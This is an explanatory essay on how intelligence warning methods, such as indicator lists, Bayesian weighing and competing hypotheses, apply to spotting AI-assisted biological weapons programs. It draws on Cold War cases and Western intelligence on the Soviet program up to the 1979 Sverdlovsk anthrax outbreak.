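# Warning indicators for AI-enabled biological weapons programs: what intelligence warning practice can teach

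## What is a warning indicator, and why are biological weapons hard to watch for?

A warning indicator is a step that analysts expect a government or armed group to take while preparing a hostile act, and that they write down before anyone has seen it happen. Intelligence services compile these steps into indicator lists so that collectors know what to look for and analysts can compare incoming reports against a fixed list. American agencies began compiling such lists in about 1948, during the first crises of the Cold War, because they feared a Soviet surprise attack.

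Biological weapons use microbes or toxins (poisons that living things produce) to harm people, animals or crops. Governments have hidden biological weapons programs for decades at a time. A newer worry is that artificial intelligence software able to answer expert questions or design biological molecules might help someone build such a weapon. Whether indicator lists could give early warning of this depends a good deal on their original purpose.

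The standard account is Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), which she first wrote in the early 1970s as a classified textbook. She spent 25 years as a senior researcher for the Watch Committee, the interagency body in Washington that met weekly to review signs of attack. She defines an indicator as a "known or theoretical step" towards hostilities, which the analyst anticipates and puts on a list. An indication is information that the step is under way, and it can be almost anything, including a photograph, a diplomatic note, a call-up of reservists, or even the absence of something. A warning is a judgement that a threat is forming, and in her view it "does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker".

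"The army recalls its reservists" is an indicator when it appears on a list of signs to watch for. A report that three districts have recalled their reservists is an indication. Warning happens when someone tells a minister that war has become probable and the minister understands. In the 1987 monograph *Warning Intelligence*, Grabo considered "indication" a well-chosen word because it means a symptom or suggestion and does not imply certainty.

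### An indicator list for an invasion

Real indicator lists are long. A Cold War list could have a dozen or more entries for the separate actions that make up a mobilisation, where an outsider might write only "mobilisation of manpower". Analysts based the entries on what any army must do before it attacks, what they knew of the particular army's doctrine, and how the same state had behaved in its last real crisis. The comparison below pairs a few of the general steps that Grabo names with what she records of the summer of 1968, when Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia on the night of 20–21 August.

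| Indicator (a step named in advance) | What happened in 1968 |
|---|---|
| Units mobilise | Some of the Soviet units that later invaded mobilised on 7–8 May |
| Forces move towards the target | The same units deployed to the border and stood ready for over three months; other Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia in June, ostensibly for an exercise |
| Troops receive combat supplies | One regiment reportedly received its basic load of ammunition on 9 May, though not for long |

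No line in the table settles the matter. The ammunition came more than three months early. In Hungary in 1956, by contrast, Soviet forces had squeezed all their preparations into a few days, and experiences like these led American analysts to stop sorting indicators into long-range and short-range ones. Grabo also cautions that even a major crisis brings out only a small fraction of the actions on a full list, and that collectors will see a smaller fraction still. But the method suits invasions tolerably well, for a plain reason. Men, vehicles and ammunition have to move, and armies have few other reasons to move them all at once. (Exercises are the awkward exception, as the June manoeuvres show.)

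### Capability and intention

An adversary's capability is what it could do, and its intention is what it has decided to do. An old military maxim holds that intelligence officers should estimate only capability, because they can count divisions but cannot know what the enemy is thinking. Grabo accepts this for field commanders, who have to prepare for whatever the enemy is able to do. She rejects it for analysts who serve a government, because ministers want to know what is going to happen, not only what could happen.

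She also doubts that capabilities are so easy to count. American estimates in the 1950s badly overstated Soviet missile forces, while estimates of ground forces during a build-up have usually been too low. Intentions were sometimes easier to judge than capabilities. During the Vietnam War, nobody seriously doubted that North Vietnam meant to supply its units in the south through Laos, but analysts struggled to work out how much got through.

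Her main argument is that a sudden and expensive growth in capability is itself evidence of intention. Her example is the Allied build-up in England in the spring of 1944. It would have been absurd for the German High Command to doubt that anyone could judge what those forces were for, because states do not ordinarily pay for such a build-up unless they expect to use it. The inference is never certain, since a government may get what it wants by threat alone, but it is stronger when the build-up is larger and departs further from normal military behaviour.

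This reasoning holds only if the preparations are expensive and look abnormal. Biological work often doesn't look abnormal, and the treaty that bans biological weapons shows why.

### A treaty that turns on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It had 189 member states in December 2025, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The treaty's central article, quoted in the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), commits members never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire microbes or toxins if the kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic [preventive], protective, or other peaceful purposes". The same article bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed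 to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. A second article requires members to destroy any banned items they already hold or divert them to peaceful use.

Under the Biological Weapons Convention, whether work with microbes is lawful depends on its purpose. The treaty does not list forbidden microbes or limit the size of a laboratory or of a fermenter, the tank in which manufacturers grow microbes for vaccines, enzymes and many other products. A country may keep dangerous microbes to develop a vaccine against them but not to make a weapon, although the building, the equipment and much of the staff could be the same in both cases. Specialists use the term "dual use" for knowledge, equipment or software that can serve both lawful and hostile purposes. The Soviet Union relied on this overlap when it placed much of its weapons program inside Biopreparat, an outwardly civilian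 organisation.

Nuclear weapons programs give observers more evidence than biological ones do. In 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, found that a reactor at Yongbyon in North Korea had stopped running between mid-August and mid-October. Its experts judged the pause long enough for refuelling, and the U.S. Department of State considered the activity consistent with continued production of material for bombs. The chemical weapons treaty sets thresholds of activity above which commercial plants must file declarations and admit inspectors. BWC members have only an annual exchange of declarations, which began in 1987 and included just over 110 states in 2024. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) proposes, among other measures, a dedicated body to assess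 compliance, which the treaty has never had.

American officials describe the difficulty most frankly in the case of Iran. The U.S. Department of State says it "remains difficult" to separate some of Iran's public health research, drug production and defensive work from activity that the treaty would forbid. It believes that Iran keeps the flexibility to turn lawful research towards producing lethal agents if its leaders ask, but does not know whether those leaders have ordered anyone to maintain that flexibility. There is very little evidence here from which to make Grabo's inference. If the assessment is right, most of the capability already exists for legitimate public health reasons, and what remains to be detected is an order to produce the agents.

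A building can still count as evidence, but only alongside other information. The department's case against Russia includes costly renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow. Many countries renovate virology laboratories, so the construction alone would not have looked suspicious. American officials found it sinister because the institute worked on weapons in Soviet times, and because Russia has never fully accounted for that work and keeps its military biological sites closed to outsiders.

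### States and small groups

The U.S. State Department defines a state biological warfare program as a "leadership-approved effort" to acquire, develop, modify, produce or retain biological agents for use or potential use as a weapon. It expects such a program to include at least one of the following: research or testing for weapons purposes, production facilities, training or war plans, and actual or attempted use.

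"Retain" and "potential" matter in that definition because a state can run a program for decades without attacking anyone. The department dates North Korea's biological weapons capability to the 1960s at the latest. Indicator lists were developed to warn of an attack at a particular time. Grabo recounts that their compilers eventually removed some preparations because they came too long before any outbreak of war to mean much. Her example of a doubtful long-term sign is the start of a drive to build large numbers of submarines. A secret weapons program is much more like that drive than like the regiment drawing ammunition, so warning of one depends on the kind of long-term indicator that practitioners had largely set aside.

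Grabo herself seems to have recognised this. In 1987 she listed cheating on arms control agreements and terrorism among the newer, more specialised warning problems, which she thought were mostly best left to experts in those subjects. She called terrorism "possibly the most difficult of all types of warning".

A small terrorist group has no general staff or written doctrine, and usually no earlier crisis for analysts to study, so two of the three sources they use to build a list of indicators offer little or nothing. Analysts must rely mainly on the third, which is working out what anyone in the group's position would have to do. A small group also lacks a state's money, sites and trained people, so it starts much further from having a weapon. It needs its own list of indicators, because evidence that four people have rented a room is different in kind from evidence that a ministry has approved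 a program.

### Two kinds of AI tool

General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous quantities of text and can answer questions, write computer code and carry out long tasks on instructions in ordinary language. The fear is that they could give people without specialist training some of the help an expert colleague would give, so developers run capability evaluations on them. Sceptics point to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by working in a laboratory.

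Biological design tools are trained on biological data, such as the sequences and structures of proteins. They predict the shapes of molecules or propose new ones. Their usual users are scientists who know what to ask for and how to test the answer, so the fear with these tools is more about what an already skilled team could achieve.

Both are dual use. Students and drug companies use them every day, so their presence in a laboratory, like that of a fermenter, is weak evidence of what the laboratory is for.

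### What governments have said about AI in state programs

US law requires the president to report every year on whether other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. The State Department prepares the report using evidence from the intelligence agencies. It uses "violation" only when the government has determined that a country broke an agreement, and "concern" when the government suspects a breach but the facts or the law remain uncertain. In the April 2025 report, which covers 2024, the department judges that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological programs and are violating the BWC. It lists China and Iran under "concern".

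The biological chapter mentions artificial intelligence once, in the entry on China. The department writes that China "probably is capable of using publicly available artificial intelligence and machine learning" tools to advance work related to biological weapons applications. This is an estimate of what China could do with tools that are open to almost everyone. The department does not claim that any Chinese institute has used AI for such work, and it offers no evidence either way. The entries on Russia, North Korea and Iran do not mention AI.

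On 22 April 2025 The Washington Times (2025), citing the State Department, reported that China's military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort". The newspaper had presented a capability as an act. Someone who read only the newspaper's version would believe that the US government had made an accusation against China that does not appear in the government's public text.

One other passage in the 2025 edition mentions biology and AI together. In June 2024 Russia and North Korea signed a partnership treaty that lists both among several fields for scientific cooperation, along with space and information technology. The U.S. Department of State quotes the clause in its nuclear chapter, where its concern is civil nuclear cooperation. The clause is evidence of an agreement to cooperate, and nobody has publicly shown more than that.

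An allegation is a government's claim that another state is doing something forbidden, and evidence is whatever would let an outsider check that claim. The department does make allegations about biology, for example that Chinese military medical institutions did toxin research with potential weapons applications in 2024, but it shows little of the underlying evidence. Some of its findings may appear only in classified annexes, so the government may have evidence that it has not published. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* reports that when the 2021 edition came out, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman dismissed it for a "lack of any conclusive evidence". A denial from an accused government carries little weight, but an outside reader cannot refute it using the public text alone. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs maintains that China has always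 supported a complete ban on weapons of mass destruction.

Better tools may also not lead states to start programs at all. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), a policy institute at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarises an October 2025 article in which Glenn Cross and Seth Carus call fears of a near-term biological arms race overstated. They argue that states have historically struggled to find effective military uses for these weapons and that any association with them is politically damaging. If they are right, a government's access to a new technology is weak evidence that it has decided to build anything. The State Department's sentence about China and AI would be just as true of any country with trained biologists and internet access, so it barely helps an analyst tell which countries have a program.

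## How does an indicator list turn observations into a warning?

An indicator list is only a set of expectations. Grabo writes that ticking off the items on it "has never produced warning, and it never will". To get a warning from the list, analysts must compare it with what is happening, decide what any matches mean and persuade someone to act. Grabo describes this work in detail.

### Writing the list

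Analysts draw many of the entries from logic and the adversary's doctrine, but Grabo thinks no amount of theory replaces a record of what the adversary did in a real crisis. She prefers a crisis that ended in war, because after one that didn't, nobody can be sure which steps were real preparations. American agencies refined their Soviet lists after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, which met that standard. For a secret weapons program, the nearest equivalent is a past program that defectors, documents or inspectors have since confirmed. There are few of these, so a list for biological weapons has to rely more on logic.

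She would keep a step on the list even if collectors would probably never detect it, since they might get lucky. She also thought that writing the list might be the most useful part, because generalists had to work with people who knew how an army mobilises and supplies itself, and spell out each step. The finished list mostly stayed in the safe. The people who wrote it hardly needed to consult it, and collectors in the field needed to know what to look for in their own area, not everything the Soviet Union might do.

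### Compiling the indications

Grabo recommends keeping a chronology, a running record of every fact, rumour or oddity that might relate to hostile action. Analysts enter each item under the date it happened, even if they heard of it months later. They note how reliable it is and include moves by their own side that might have provoked a reaction. They don't need to prove that the items belong together. Events that seemed unrelated may turn out to have begun at about the same time, which suggests a single decision behind them.

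A shared record of this kind might have helped in 1962. Analysts had noticed odd Soviet behaviour since early that year. But those who studied Berlin and the Soviet Union worked largely apart from those who studied Latin America until shortly before the Americans found nuclear missiles in Cuba in October. In September Moscow had announced that it was raising the readiness of its forces. Analysts saw only in retrospect that it had probably timed this to the arrival of the first missiles.

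Critics complained that chronologies make coincidences look like a plan. Grabo concedes the risk but replies that, after a crisis, people nearly always judge more of the information relevant than they did at the time. This defence is weaker than it sounds because her evidence comes largely from crises, and agencies seldom review quiet years in which many odd reports led nowhere.

Analysts are also slow to accept a kind of event they have not seen before. Two North Vietnamese regiments reached South Vietnam in the winter of 1964–65, and American specialists took ten months to accept that the regiments were there. Once they accepted that North Vietnam was sending whole regiments, they rarely took more than two months to accept later arrivals.

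### Weighing them together

A government preparing for war does many things that it also does in peacetime. To pick out the ones that matter, Grabo asked "how rare is it?", meaning how often the same thing has happened without a war. Full national mobilisation and the release of nuclear weapons to commanders in the field hardly ever happen without one. A few indicators like these can outweigh many common ones, and she thought it a great disservice to tell people that all indicators are ambiguous.

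She also suggests five questions about the evidence as a whole. Are the leaders committed to their goal? Could force achieve it? Do they have enough force, or are they assembling it? Have they run out of political options? Is the risk tolerable? For the Soviet Union in August 1968, she answers yes to all five. For the Soviet quarrel with China in 1969, she answers a firm yes only to the first, and no major war followed. The questions assume that leaders calculate sensibly, so an analyst using them would not have predicted the missiles in Cuba, where she thinks Moscow grossly misjudged the American reaction.

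Missing evidence needs equal care, because a report of no troop movements is reassuring only if someone was watching the roads. Grabo wants collectors to say which parts of the country they covered, and she warns against the phrase "we have no evidence that" when the chance of getting such evidence was poor. She also notes that a routine statement that a country's forces are in their normal state would probably be correct even if no information had come in, because things are normal about 95 per cent of the time.

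### What one sign is worth

Both rarity and normality have a place in Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that shows how far a new piece of evidence should change a belief. In its simplest form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the chance that the threat is real divided by the chance that it is not, before analysts see the sign. They come from the base rate, which is how common the threat is among all the cases analysts are watching. The likelihood ratio measures the sign's diagnostic value. It is how often the sign appears when the threat is real divided by how often it appears when there is no threat. The posterior odds are the odds after analysts take the sign into account.

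Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2 per cent of the facilities under watch belong to illicit weapons programs, and that a certain sign is present at 90 per cent of those facilities and 30 per cent of lawful ones. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3. The prior odds that a facility is illicit are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 49 for a facility that shows the sign, a probability of about 5.8 per cent.

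Only about 6 per cent of the facilities that show the sign are illicit. Many people would guess a much higher figure because nearly every illicit program shows it. Out of 10,000 facilities, 200 are illicit, and 180 of those show the sign. But 30 per cent of the 9,800 lawful facilities, or 2,940, show it too. That makes 3,120 facilities with the sign, of which 180 are illicit.

A second, independent sign of equal strength multiplies the odds by 3 again, raising them to 9 to 49, a probability of about 15.5 per cent. "Independent" means that among illicit programs, and likewise among lawful facilities, those with one sign are no more likely than the rest to have the other. If the second sign merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 5.8 per cent. This could happen when two agencies pass on the same informant's story, or when two entries on a list describe the same event. Grabo complains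 that in a crisis analysts have to wade through situation reports that repeat data from 48 hours earlier, which someone counting ticks would count again.

The same arithmetic explains her interest in rarity. A sign that appeared in half of illicit programs but only 1 per cent of lawful facilities would have a likelihood ratio of 50, and by itself would raise the probability from 2 per cent to slightly over 50 per cent. A sign that is absent from many real programs can therefore be much stronger evidence than one that nearly all of them share with ordinary laboratories.

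Absence works the same way. If analysts establish that the original sign is missing, the ratio is 10 divided by 70, and the probability drops from 2 per cent to about 0.3. If nobody was in a position to see the sign, the ratio is 1 and they have learned nothing. (A government that hides the sign makes its apparent absence less reassuring.)

### Using the rule on real cases

Researchers have applied Bayes' rule to past crises, and Grabo reports two results. For the Korean War, the information available by mid-November 1950 gave odds of 3 to 1 that China would intervene on a large scale, which it did later that month. For Cuba, the odds in mid-September 1962 were more than 3 to 1 against the arrival of strategic missiles, but they were even by the end of the first week of October, about a week before the missiles were discovered. The method would have shown the danger in Cuba rising quickly,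 though it would not have produced a firm warning.

She is wary of such reconstructions. People who work backwards from a known outcome tend to leave out the false and irrelevant reports that analysts had to read at the time. The ratios are also matters of opinion, and an analyst who dislikes the answer can adjust them until the total matches what he already believed. She thinks it hardly matters whether the result is 65 or 75 per cent. She values the method because it makes people examine each report separately and discover where they disagree. The rule also helped in university experiments, where people who used it reached higher probabilities after strong evidence than people who relied on intuition, who tended to adjust their estimates too little.

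The inputs are even less certain for secret weapons programs. Nobody can count the programs that have stayed hidden, so the base rate is a guess. The rule is most useful here as a check on reasoning, because analysts who apply it have to ask how often a suspicious sign appears where there is no weapons program.

### Heuer's table of hypotheses

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer, a long-serving CIA officer, described a method that needs no numbers, which he called analysis of competing hypotheses. He worried that analysts settle on the most likely explanation and then collect evidence for it, without noticing that most of that evidence fits other explanations equally well.

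Analysts using Heuer's method first list every reasonable hypothesis, and then the evidence, including any expected signs that are missing. They draw up a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Taking one piece of evidence at a time, they mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis. Evidence that fits all of them has no diagnostic value, however striking it looks. Heuer compares it to a fever, which is a sign that a patient is ill but gives a doctor little help in identifying the illness. Analysts then favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. They check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong. Finally, they name future events that would change their minds, and these events form a short indicator list.

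The table counts an event twice if two rows describe it, and it doesn't require analysts to consider the base rate.

Tests of the method have given mixed results. Grabo's book cites an experiment, published by Robert Folker in 2000, in which familiarity with structured comparison gave analysts an advantage when they worked through two historical scenarios. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use Heuer's method or to work without it. Those trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced the habit of favouring one's first idea was mixed, and it may have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. The table is still useful because it lets a colleague see how someone reached a conclusion, but there is little reason to trust a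 conclusion more because it came from a table.

The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013), a primer for analysts, includes a simpler exercise called a premortem. Analysts suppose their current judgement is wrong and look for other hypotheses that better explain the evidence that doesn't fit it.

### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Japan's attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 is the classic case of evidence that looked clear only afterwards. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter used "signal" for a piece of evidence that points to a particular danger and "noise" for the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it.

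In September 1941 the Americans, who were reading Japan's diplomatic codes, intercepted a request from Tokyo to its consulate in Honolulu for the positions of warships in Pearl Harbor. The purpose of the request was easy to see after the attack. But at the time Tokyo was also asking for reports on shipping at other ports, and American officials had plenty of evidence pointing to an attack in South-East Asia. In Hawaii, the army commander was mainly worried about sabotage. A request for ship positions therefore seemed about as likely whether or not Japan meant to strike Hawaii, so its likelihood ratio looked close to 1. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans had the relevant information but could not pick it out from the rest.

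Grabo agrees that the problem is usually poor analysis of available information, though inexperienced people tend to blame a lack of information. She describes an exception in August 1961, when East Germany closed the border inside Berlin. American analysts had examined their evidence carefully, but it suggested that East Germany would take the milder step of cutting off access to the city from the surrounding countryside. Grabo struggles to name any indication that was ignored. Hindsight can make a missed signal look obvious, and it can also lead investigators to assume a signal was missed when there was none.

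### Missed threats and false alarms

Even with good analysis, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to issue a warning. The table below uses the same hypothetical set of 10,000 facilities, 200 of them illicit. It assumes four independent signs, each present in 90 per cent of illicit programs and 30 per cent of lawful facilities, and shows how the results change as analysts require more signs before issuing a warning.

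| Signs that must all be present | Illicit programs found | Illicit programs missed | Lawful facilities wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 20 | 2,940 |
| 2 | 162 | 38 | 882 |
| 3 | 146 | 54 | 265 |
| 4 | 131 | 69 | 79 |

A strict rule flags almost none of the innocent facilities but misses about a third of the programs. Which row is best depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, and that can't be settled by arithmetic. Grabo compares an even chance that a country will finish a new road to its border with an even chance that it will attack. A minister who would ignore the road has to do something about the possible attack, even though the odds are the same. She thinks even a remote chance of the gravest dangers deserves serious attention and probably action.

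People also move the threshold for worse reasons, such as having just been surprised. Many American officials who had not expected the invasion of Czechoslovakia soon became convinced that Romania would be next. The Soviet build-up before the first invasion had been massive, but there was almost no sign of troops gathering on the Romanian border. The officials were demanding less evidence because they had just missed an invasion. Only evidence that better distinguishes real threats from harmless activity can reduce missed threats and false alarms at once.

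### From a judgement to a warning

Readers can misunderstand even a sound judgement because of its wording. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's estimates office, found that colleagues who had drafted reports together understood words such as "possible" differently. One scale that Grabo reproduces puts "probable" at 60 to 90 per cent and "improbable" at 10 to 40. The invented facility with two signs has a probability of 15.5 per cent, which makes it an improbable threat on that scale. An official might stop reading at "improbable", although the evidence has made the threat nearly eight times as likely as it was at the start.

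Grabo also objects to the phrase "if he should decide to do so" in reports that an enemy could attack. She argues that governments don't move armies without a reason, so a government that is moving its army has probably already decided something, and the phrase falsely reassures readers that there is still time.

In Korea, a reasonably good judgement did not lead to action. American-led forces first detected Chinese troops there in late October 1950. On 15 November the interagency committee in Washington reached a judgement that Grabo considers a substantial warning of major intervention, though not as loud or clear as it might have been. No one halted the advance towards the Chinese border, and on 26 November the Chinese launched their main offensive. People remember this as a great intelligence failure, in Grabo's view because nobody acted on the intelligence.

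In *Beyond the Binary*, Nikki Ikani (2025) argues that a single verdict of success or failure hides where a warning process broke down. Ikani rates three aspects of a warning separately. The analytical rating covers whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time. The process rating covers whether the warning reached the right people while they could still use it. The political rating covers whether those people took the warning seriously and considered what to do, even if they then rejected it for good reasons. Each aspect gets one of five grades: full success, near success, moderate success/failure, significant failure or complete failure. Ikani tried the scheme on three cases.

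| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| The EU before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

In the American case, intelligence agencies had identified the Russian hackers inside the Democratic Party's network by 2015. An FBI agent called the party to warn it, but the switchboard transferred him to a general help desk. The party did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and in July WikiLeaks published 20,000 of its emails.

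In the European case, the warnings reached the EU's foreign ministers, but some came from the Polish and Swedish ministers, whom colleagues dismissed as habitual hawks on Russia. The British failure began earlier, with the analysis. Officials had long ranked a pandemic among the gravest risks to the country, but they planned for the wrong disease, influenza. In 2018 they gave pandemic influenza the top impact score of five and newly identified diseases only three.

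The grades are one scholar's reading of 23 public records and some secondary sources, and another reader might grade some of them one step higher or lower. The scheme also depends on knowing what eventually happened, which is sometimes difficult. Ikani quotes Mary McCarthy, a writer on warning, as saying that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms", because a government warned in time may deter the attack or reduce its effects. When nothing happens after a warning, an outsider often cannot tell whether the analysts were wrong or the government used the warning well.

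Under this scheme, a warning can succeed without preventing anything. American agencies told their government that Russia might invade Ukraine in February 2022 and described the plan in detail. The Biden administration believed them, which Ikani counts as a success. Officials in Paris and Berlin also heard the American warnings but were not convinced, partly because they remembered the mistaken American intelligence on Iraq two decades earlier. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the Russians invaded.

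## Why did Western intelligence miss the scale of the Soviet program?

The Soviet biological weapons program lasted more than 60 years, but Western governments learned how large it was only in its last three years, from people who had worked in it. Those governments had long suspected that the program existed. American analysts knew the name of its main test site by 1951 and had photographs of the site by 1957. But they doubted what the photographs showed, and they saw little of the much bigger program that the Soviet Union built under cover of a civilian industry in the 1970s.

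### A weapons program behind a civilian industry

The Red Army began the program under a secret 1928 decree and ran it mainly through its own institutes for four decades. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, about two years after the United States announced it was giving up its own biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972, and the program violated the treaty from the day it took effect.

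Soviet scientists had pressed for the program's expansion. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) describes Soviet biology as a backward field whose leaders decided to "play the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country. By the late 1960s, Soviet generals had plenty of nuclear weapons and had begun to see biological weapons as less important. In *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, Smithson (2025) writes that they changed their view after the well-connected biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov argued that the latest biotechnology should serve weapons. A foreign analyst who considered only the Soviet army's needs would have missed a good part of the reason for the program.

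In 1973 another decree created Biopreparat. It officially belonged to the ministry for the medical and microbiological industries, but the Ministry of Defence funded it, supplied most of its staff and supervised its work. Many of its plants sold drugs and veterinary products at home and abroad. Smithson puts the whole program at 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 people. Roughly 30,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 for a directorate of the Ministry of Defence and 10,000 for the Ministry of Agriculture. Institutes of the Ministry of Health and the Academy of Sciences also took part. *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis 1999) gives Biopreparat alone 52 sites and at least 50,000 people, though the site count includes garages and workshops. The totals differ because they rest on insiders' recollections, but in all of them the military institutes were the smaller part of the program.

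Few of those people could have described the program to a foreigner. Smithson describes four levels of access. Recruits at first believed they were doing ordinary research on disease. At the second level, their superiors told them the work was a defence against an American program, and they learned it was offensive only at the third. Most never knew the full range of work even in their own institute. A junior scientist who met a Western colleague could therefore have said sincerely that his institute worked on defence.

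Historians still depend heavily on former insiders. Researchers obtained some Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, but Russia keeps the documents on the original decision secret. Zilinskas notes that none of the officers who ran the program has described it except to deny its existence or purpose. Any judgement of how much the West missed therefore depends on comparing old intelligence reports with an incomplete reconstruction of the program.

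### The island in the Aral Sea

The program's outdoor test site was on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. The army brought it fully into use in 1936, closed it during the Second World War and reopened it in the 1950s. The Americans learned the island's name from a report compiled by Walter Hirsch, one of two German intelligence officers they captured in 1945 who had questioned Soviet prisoners of war about secret weapons work. Most of the report dealt with chemical weapons. Much of that part matched what the Americans already knew, so they gave some credence to the rest.

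*The Enigma of Soviet BW* (biological warfare), a secret 1965 review by Lexow and Hoptman that the CIA released in 1994, describes how analysts followed up this lead. They started by assuming that Moscow had probably built a program comparable to the large American one, which was public knowledge, and the Japanese one, which the Soviets knew about, in response to them. They studied the Aral Sea's fishing, transport, geology, marine biology and weather so thoroughly that Lexow and Hoptman thought some of them probably knew the region better than its inhabitants did. They found very little about Vozrozhdeniye, but Soviet authors had written very little about the other islands either, so the analysts sensibly did not treat the lack of information as suspicious.

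In 1957 high-altitude photographs showed more than 150 buildings on the island, barracks for about 1,400 people, a walled compound and five outlying centres, each with a tower. The photo interpreters knew of the old suspicion and immediately proposed a biological test site. They then considered and rejected other possibilities, including a chemical or missile range, a fish-processing works, a prison and a training camp for secret police. They felt sure only that the site was military.

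The biological explanation was the leading one after others had been eliminated, but Lexow and Hoptman did not accept it, for three reasons. The grids where testers would take measurements looked small and poorly defined compared with those at American proving grounds and at the Soviet chemical proving ground. The photographs showed no sophisticated airstrip or other sign of the air support that the reviewers thought necessary. And the prevailing wind blew towards a smaller island three miles away, which had some 35 buildings and presumably people.

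These objections are the best-documented case in this history of mirror-imaging, the assumption that another government reasons or builds as one's own would. An American test range had large grids and a good airfield, and its managers would not have put a settlement downwind, so the analysts expected the same of a Soviet range. The comparison with the Soviet chemical range was sounder because it relied on Soviet practice, but it still assumed that the army would build two quite different kinds of range alike.

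The search itself had also begun with mirror-imaging. Analysts expected a Soviet program because America had one, and they were right that it existed. But when they looked at the actual site, reasoning from the American example misled them.

Lexow and Hoptman based their review's broader conclusion on a lack of evidence. They argued that a highly developed Soviet program "should have surfaced" since the war, as the nuclear and chemical programs had. But in the same review they complained of tight Soviet security, censored scientific journals and low-quality information, and asked for more spies. Under those conditions, an advanced program could easily have stayed hidden. Grabo's warning about the phrase "we have no evidence that" applies here.

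The two men wrote that there was "no firm evidence" of an offensive program, which accurately described their files, and they called for continued watchfulness. But their review changed the starting assumption from a large hidden program to limited activity with weapons of uncertain value. According to Smithson, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, still called the island only a "candidate" test site as late as 1986.

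### The estimate of 1969

In February 1969 American agencies produced a joint estimate of Soviet chemical and biological warfare capabilities. CIA's *Secretariat Summary of USIB Agenda for 13 February* (1969) describes it as a regularly scheduled estimate, requested by the head of the DIA on the army's behalf to replace two from 1963 and 1964.

Smithson summarises its main judgements. The Soviet military doubted the value of biological weapons because their effects were delayed and hard to predict, and the Soviet population was itself vulnerable. Moscow had defences against them and some ability to retaliate in kind. Front-line commanders might receive permission to use them if forced to retreat, but political considerations "would weigh very heavily" against the Soviet Union using them first.

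That November, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed. Smithson writes that the estimate informed his decision, which is likely, but nobody outside government can tell how much it mattered. The National Security Council had discussed the subject a week earlier and had a briefing on Soviet weapons by the CIA's director, Richard Helms. That briefing is unpublished, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the official list of documents from the review.

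Smithson considers the estimate "far off the mark" because Soviet war plans provided for biological attacks on Western targets in a total war. The criticism is fair if those plans already existed in 1969, but much of the detail about them comes from defectors who described the 1980s. Smithson also writes that Soviet generals were losing interest in biological weapons in the late 1960s, so the estimate may have described their attitude reasonably well. Within three years, however, the leadership had decided to expand the program, and an estimate of the military's thinking in early 1969 was then a poor guide to what the military was building.

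By then the West was paying less attention. Davis recalls that after 1972 governments moved or retired the staff who understood biological weapons, closed intelligence desks and cut budgets. He attributes this to "nuclear blindness", the belief that only the size of the explosion matters. In 1979 a senior British official described the biological threat as "nebulous".

### Sverdlovsk: rumours first, pictures afterwards

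In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began dying of anthrax, a bacterial disease that usually affects livestock. The city had a military biological institute in a closed area called Compound 19. More than 60 people died over about six weeks, and no Western government noticed at the time.

*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects 32 American documents, most of them declassified intelligence reports, that trace the case almost month by month. In October 1979 a Russian-language émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident, with few details. The CIA's first report that month relied on an émigré who spoke of 40 to 60 deaths. Its analysts knew of a suspect installation in the city but thought the evidence insufficient. They also assumed that Soviet laboratories were quite cautious, remarking that it would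 be surprising if the Soviets were working with an agent for which they had no effective antidote or vaccine.

American analysts went back to their satellite images and intercepted communications from the previous spring only after fuller press accounts appeared in early 1980. They found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. The agencies had held this material for most of a year without understanding its importance, because nobody had a reason to ask what was happening in that suburb in April.

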